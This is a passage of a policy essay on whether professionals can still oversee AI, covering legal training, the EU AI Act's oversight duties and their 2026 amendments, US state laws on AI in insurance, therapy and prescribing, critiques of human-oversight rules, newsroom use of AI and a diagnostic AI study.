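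*AI and jobs* (2025) describes another trial, by Schwarcz and colleagues, in which law students used two AI tools on six realistic tasks. The benefit was greatest on the most complex task with a clear structure. Some students used AI to extend their reasoning, while others seemed to let it do the work without thinking critically about the result.

These trials measured work done with AI. No published experiment appears to have tested lawyers or law students without AI after a period of relying on it, so there is no direct evidence that AI erodes lawyers' skills or keeps students from developing them. Trials with programmers suggest that the effect would depend on whether students asked the AI for explanations or for finished answers.

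### Training lawyers who no longer do the reading

Faulconbridge, Sarwar and Spring studied how professionals respond to AI by changing the boundaries of their work. Where senior staff interpret the material and software does the trainees' reading, as in the English firms, someone still has to learn enough to replace the senior staff.

In their paper on generative systems, Faulconbridge and colleagues point out that professions traditionally train juniors through apprenticeship, in which they learn by performing and mastering key tasks. A trainee who spent days looking for one useful ruling also read many useless ones, and presumably learned to tell them apart. AI removes most of that reading. It can also hide the loss. Studies of writing tasks have found that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers, so a partner who receives ten polished memos may not be able to tell which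 trainees understood the law.

The same paper borrows a distinction between *delegated* tasks, which a person gives to AI and then checks carefully, and *automated* tasks, which nobody checks. Under the signing rule, lawyers may delegate their research but not automate it. Firms have responded with policies on approved tools and training in how to use them, as Opinion 512 and the Ayinde ruling encourage. These measures teach juniors that AI invents cases and that they must look up each citation, but not how to recognise a weak argument or notice a missing authority.

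To be able to check an AI's research, lawyers still need to research some questions themselves. A firm could have trainees write down the leading cases and the best argument against the client before they see the AI's answer, then discuss the differences with a senior lawyer. This would cost the firm both people's time, and clients may refuse to pay for research that software does in minutes. Courts put little pressure on firms to pay for it, because they usually step in only after something has gone wrong. In the Georgia case, the penalty included 12 hours of legal education for the prosecutor, who had qualified long before.

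## Laws that reserve decisions for qualified people

Judges can punish a lawyer only after a false citation has reached the court. Legislators have tried to act earlier, with laws that require a qualified person to oversee an AI system or to make certain decisions instead of it. These laws give professions legal authority over work that software might otherwise do, but they do much less to ensure that the professionals can still do that work.

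### What the EU requires of overseers

The main oversight duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in many medical devices and AI used for hiring, credit scoring and helping judges research the law. Most of the software that auditors, programmers and practising lawyers use is not classed as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company that builds a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The company must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias.

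According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The organisation must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it if there is reason to think it has become a risk. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the 2026 amendments left the wording on overseers unchanged.

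Together the two articles cover most of what an overseer needs, but neither mentions how much time an overseer should have for each case. A regulator could treat time as part of the "necessary support".

Neither article requires anyone to test the overseers or keep them in practice. If a hospital's endoscopists got worse at finding polyps, it might no longer be providing "necessary competence", but it wouldn't know if it had never measured their unassisted performance. Many organisations seem unprepared to show even basic compliance. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams asked about human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. A chart can show who has the authority to overrule a system, but not whether that person would recognise an error.

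The amendments also weakened a separate duty on training. The original Act required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they only have to support the development of this knowledge, and need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Legislators thought the stricter duty too burdensome, particularly for small firms. The change may matter little for professional oversight, since knowing how AI works does not teach a radiologist to recognise a tumour. A rule requiring regular checks of professionals' skills, like pilots' simulator checks, would be more useful. The Commission could recommend such checks in the guidelines it must now write on applying Article 26.

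### Duties that start in 2027 and 2028

No hospital or employer has yet had to comply with Article 26, so its enforcement can't be judged yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amending law moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

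One official reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines and had finished only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The device industry also wanted the postponement, which MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* describes as one of the trade body's key recommendations. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendments, arguing that the Act overregulates and that legislators only gave themselves more time.

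Many systems may be exempt from the duties even after these take effect, because a system already on the market by then must comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. A private clinic could install a polyp detector in 2027 and use it for years without any duty under Article 26. The exemption therefore applies to the older systems that are most likely to have become infrastructural AI. But vendors update their products, and an update that changed the design significantly would end the exemption.

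AI in medical devices could be exempted from these rules before they apply. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving devices to a part of the Act where very few of its provisions would apply directly, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that a similar amendment would leave medical AI "high-risk" in name but free of meaningful obligations. Medical AI kept its high-risk status in the 2026 deal, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), but the revision of device law will probably decide whether these rules apply to it. Parliament was due to vote on that revision in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026).

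Legislators have already moved industrial machinery out of the AI Act's main rules and told the Commission to copy the design requirements, including Article 14, into machinery law. Their list of provisions to copy omits Article 26. If they did the same for medical devices, a polyp detector would still have to be designed so that doctors could overrule it, but the AI Act would no longer require hospitals to assign competent people to oversee it.

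### Who may refuse treatment in California

American states have gone further than the EU in one respect, by reserving some decisions for licensed people. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, health insurers may use AI to process requests for coverage, but software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision after considering the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation.

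The California Medical Association, which represents the state's doctors, sponsored the bill. State law had already reserved these refusals for licensed clinicians, so the doctors were defending their existing authority against software that could make it a formality.

A law that reserves a decision for a qualified person achieves little if that person signs without reviewing the case. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. It said a computer had picked out the claims and the doctors had signed off the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the report and defended the system as a way to speed up routine payments.

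California's wording should rule out 1.2-second reviews, because nobody can consider a patient's history that quickly. To enforce it, regulators would need records of how long each reviewer spent. There is little public evidence of penalties so far. The Act requires insurers to review the performance of their AI tools periodically, but it doesn't require them to review the performance of the doctors who check those tools.

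California does have an unusual way to find out how good those checks are. Patients who are refused care can appeal to independent doctors, and in recent years about seven in ten who did so got the care. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the share of all refusals that are wrong may be lower. But the state could have independent doctors review a random sample of all refusals, appealed or not, and compare the results for those that began with an AI recommendation with the results for the rest.

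Two similar laws took effect in 2026, Nebraska's in January and Arizona's in July. Nebraska's prohibits using AI as the sole basis for refusing care as medically unnecessary. An insurer could comply by adding a person who contributes almost nothing to the decision. Arizona's, which the state's medical association supported, requires a medical director to review each such refusal personally and exercise independent judgement. Arizona's wording is better, but an inspector would have little evidence of whether the director had exercised that judgement.

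### AI therapy in Illinois

Illinois went furthest in August 2025, when it banned anyone from offering therapy through AI. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work and, if the client consents, to help with records of sessions. They may not let it talk to clients as a therapist or make treatment decisions, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. The state's professional regulator can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, which includes many therapists, campaigned for the law.

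The law's first visible effect was that a company withdrew its product. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Ash, an app built for mental health support, had stopped serving people in Illinois. Its makers complained that the law had shut out apps like theirs while leaving general chatbots free to cause harm. They had an interest in saying so, but they identified a real weakness. A company can avoid the word "therapy", and people in distress can still confide in a chatbot that isn't marketed as a therapist.

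If good AI therapy is possible, the ban also keeps people from getting it. In a randomised trial published by Dartmouth College researchers in 2025, people with depression who used Therabot, a purpose-built chatbot, improved more than people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations for safety, so the trial is better evidence for supervised AI therapy, which Illinois could have allowed, than for an app on its own.

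### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah, by contrast, announced in January 2026 that the company Doctronic would let AI renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The state suspended part of doctors' jurisdiction over prescribing through a programme that can temporarily relax its rules for companies testing AI.

The AI can only renew medicines that a clinician has already prescribed and that are on a list of about 190 common drugs. The list excludes injections, painkillers that are open to abuse, and drugs for attention deficit disorder. The AI asks the patient questions and refers doubtful cases to a doctor. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI works alone, and the company carries malpractice insurance for the AI's decisions. A pharmacist still dispenses the medicine and may notice a dangerous combination.

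The American Medical Association objected that AI working without a physician's input puts patients and doctors at risk. A patient's health can change between prescriptions, and a doctor may notice a new symptom the patient did not think to mention. But a busy doctor may approve a renewal with one click, and a patient who can't get an appointment may run out of medicine. A fair assessment would compare AI renewals with the renewals patients get now.

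The pilot's most widely quoted result doesn't make that comparison. Doctronic reported that its AI's treatment plans were consistent with clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations from before the pilot. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of them. Agreement also can't show who was right when the two differed, or whether both were wrong.

The first 250 checks are better evidence, but they can't rule out rare errors. If doctors found no serious mistake in 250 renewals, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, or 12,000 mistakes in a million renewals. Utah could learn more by having doctors keep checking a random sample and by planting a few unsafe requests to see whether the AI refers them. Utah should also test the doctors with the same requests.

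### Ben Green's case against human oversight rules

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks that laws like the EU's can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some ban decisions made solely by machine, some protect officials' freedom to overrule the machine, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

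Green's first claim is that people can't reliably do what these policies require. They defer to bad advice, reject good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. The second, more original claim is that the policies help officials justify using flawed or controversial algorithms. When critics object, officials promise that a person will check every decision, which makes the algorithm acceptable even though the person can't keep that promise. The person becomes a "moral crumple zone", whom the agency and the vendor can blame when something goes wrong.

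Green would replace this with institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all, and show by experiment that its staff could oversee it as planned. It could then go ahead only after public review and democratic approval. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* recommends the idea to European legislators. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, shares the underlying worry that people treat human oversight "as a panacea".

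The evidence for Green's first claim is strong but mixed. Physicians in the Swedish study of wrong ECG printouts corrected about 60% of the errors, which is far from reliable but much better than nothing. The second claim depends on whether organisations would hold back from adopting AI without the promise of a human check. A government agency might, because it needs political support. But hundreds of American hospitals installed Epic's sepsis model without any law requiring oversight, so repealing oversight rules would probably not have stopped them.

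Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, accept that checking outputs one by one is fragile, and argue that for AI agents it becomes unworkable. Their example is an agent that answers dozens of a research leader's emails an hour. If she approves every reply, she might as well write them herself, and if she only looks at monthly totals, she'll miss a breach of confidence. They propose that she set rules, limits and values in advance, and list when the agent must stop and ask. Afterwards she would inspect what it did and revise the rules.

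This moves oversight to a point where a person has time to think, but she still needs the expertise to foresee what could go wrong and recognise it in the logs. Baum and colleagues also hold that whoever sets the rules must answer for the results, even without being at fault, because that person had the chance to take precautions. In a hospital, this would make the managers who configure the system more responsible than the nurse who receives its alerts.

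Another approach is to create a new profession to oversee AI. *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) proposes licensed "AI Architects" who would have to sign off certain systems during development and before use. They would carry insurance, be personally liable for negligence and risk losing their licence. In return, the law would protect them from dismissal for refusing to sign. That protection is the best part of the proposal, because it gives the person held responsible the power to stop the system. But an architect can't foresee every failure, and the proposal doesn't explain how architects would stay competent as AI takes over more of the work of building AI.

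### Editors who keep control of the meaning

Journalism shows that a profession can keep its authority and still lose control. Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, interviewed 16 people working in or with news media in Germany, China and Malaysia. The interviewees would let AI change a story's length, language or tone, but insisted that journalists decide what the story means. In Abbott's terms, they gave up part of the execution and kept the judgement.

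This distinction is hard to maintain. One producer pointed out that "they opened their shops again" is neutral, while "they could open their shops again" implies that something had stopped them. A manager also expected that nobody could read every version of a story if there were a thousand.

Yu and colleagues tested this by having language models adapt 12 articles for five audiences. The models generally preserved each article's main idea but kept only about 75% of the facts and qualifications that the researchers considered essential. Telling the models to preserve the meaning raised that figure by only about five percentage points. An editor who had approved the original might never learn what the other versions left out.

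Journalists have even less control over what AI leaves out of their research. In the study, researchers asked three AI systems an open question on the subject of a German investigation that was freely available online. Two failed to find the relevant figures and the third gave wrong ones. All three answered correctly when given the web address, but a journalist who has the address doesn't need the search. The journalists interviewed mostly treated such gaps as something to fix with better prompts or source checks, but checking the sources AI returns can't reveal the ones it missed.

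The study is small, and it didn't compare AI with ordinary search engines, which also miss things. One journalist admitted that reporters' own habits can be narrow too, such as ringing the same experts, so AI might widen the range of sources overall. The study is better evidence that editors can't see some of the choices AI makes than that the resulting news is worse.

The EU's AI Act normally requires publishers to disclose that AI wrote a text on a matter of public interest, but it exempts them if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility. A newsroom with a responsible editor can therefore qualify even if that editor could not have noticed what was missing. Journalists already accept the responsibility. One recalled a colleague, busy and under stress, who had to leave her position over an AI-generated image in a report. A junior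 journalist said, "With my pay and resources I can only verify so far."

### Protecting the public or protecting an income

Professional associations say they support these laws to protect the public. A sceptic would point out that the laws also protect members' work. Doctors gain when insurers refuse fewer treatments, therapists gain when chatbots can't compete with them, and some doctors charge for appointments to renew prescriptions.

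Earlier disputes over such laws support the sceptic. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner et al., 2016) studied American states' restrictions on what nurse practitioners may do without a doctor, which doctors had defended as a matter of safety. It found that stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3% to 16%, with no sign of an effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums.

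A rule can still be good if its supporters have selfish motives. The California law may raise doctors' incomes and also help patients whose insurers would otherwise refuse them care. A profession's willingness to accept rules that burden its own members is a more revealing test. Pilots' unions want two pilots in every cockpit, which protects jobs, but pilots also accept regular tests that can ground them. The state laws reserve work for doctors and therapists without requiring them to show that they can catch an AI's mistakes. That omission, even if unintended, makes the argument that these laws protect the public harder to believe.

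### When the machine gives better answers

A study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 strengthened the sceptic's case. It compared the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases, which both worked through by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials.

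Generalists would normally refer such cases to a specialist, so the 36% understates what medicine as a whole can do. But the gap was also wide on more typical emergency cases, at 80% to 47%. These results are strong evidence against the argument that diagnosis should be reserved for doctors because they are more accurate.

They also make a simple rule that the doctor's answer must prevail look dangerous. Take 100 of the very hard cases, and suppose that the physician and the AI make their mistakes independently:

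| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 30 | 53 |
| AI wrong | 6 | 11 |

A physician who always replaced the AI's answer with their own would correct six errors and introduce 53. Six is probably an overestimate, because cases the AI gets wrong are likely to be hard for the physician too.

A doctor can check an AI's diagnosis without diagnosing the case again, though. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may still see that the AI's diagnosis can't explain the patient's rash, or order the test that would confirm the AI's diagnosis. Microsoft's figures measure how often physicians found the answer themselves. Assessing their oversight requires knowing how often they would spot one of the AI's 17 wrong answers without rejecting many of its 83 right ones, which can't be worked out from their own diagnostic scores. That rate might be high enough to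 justify the check or so low that the check does harm.

Average accuracy is also a poor guide to unusual failures. A system that is right 83% of the time on published cases may do much worse when a laboratory mislabels a sample or a new disease appears. A doctor or nurse at the bedside is well placed to notice that a result belongs to the wrong patient. But no doctor, however skilled, could see a gradual decline in accuracy across thousands of patients from a few cases. Detecting and stopping it requires someone with access to the records and the authority to switch the system off, and that person need not be a doctor.

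Checking an AI's answers requires evidence that doesn't come from the AI. Microsoft could score its system only because the published cases came with established diagnoses. Without biopsies, follow-up appointments and people able to interpret the results, a hospital that let AI make its diagnoses could not tell whether the 83% figure still held.
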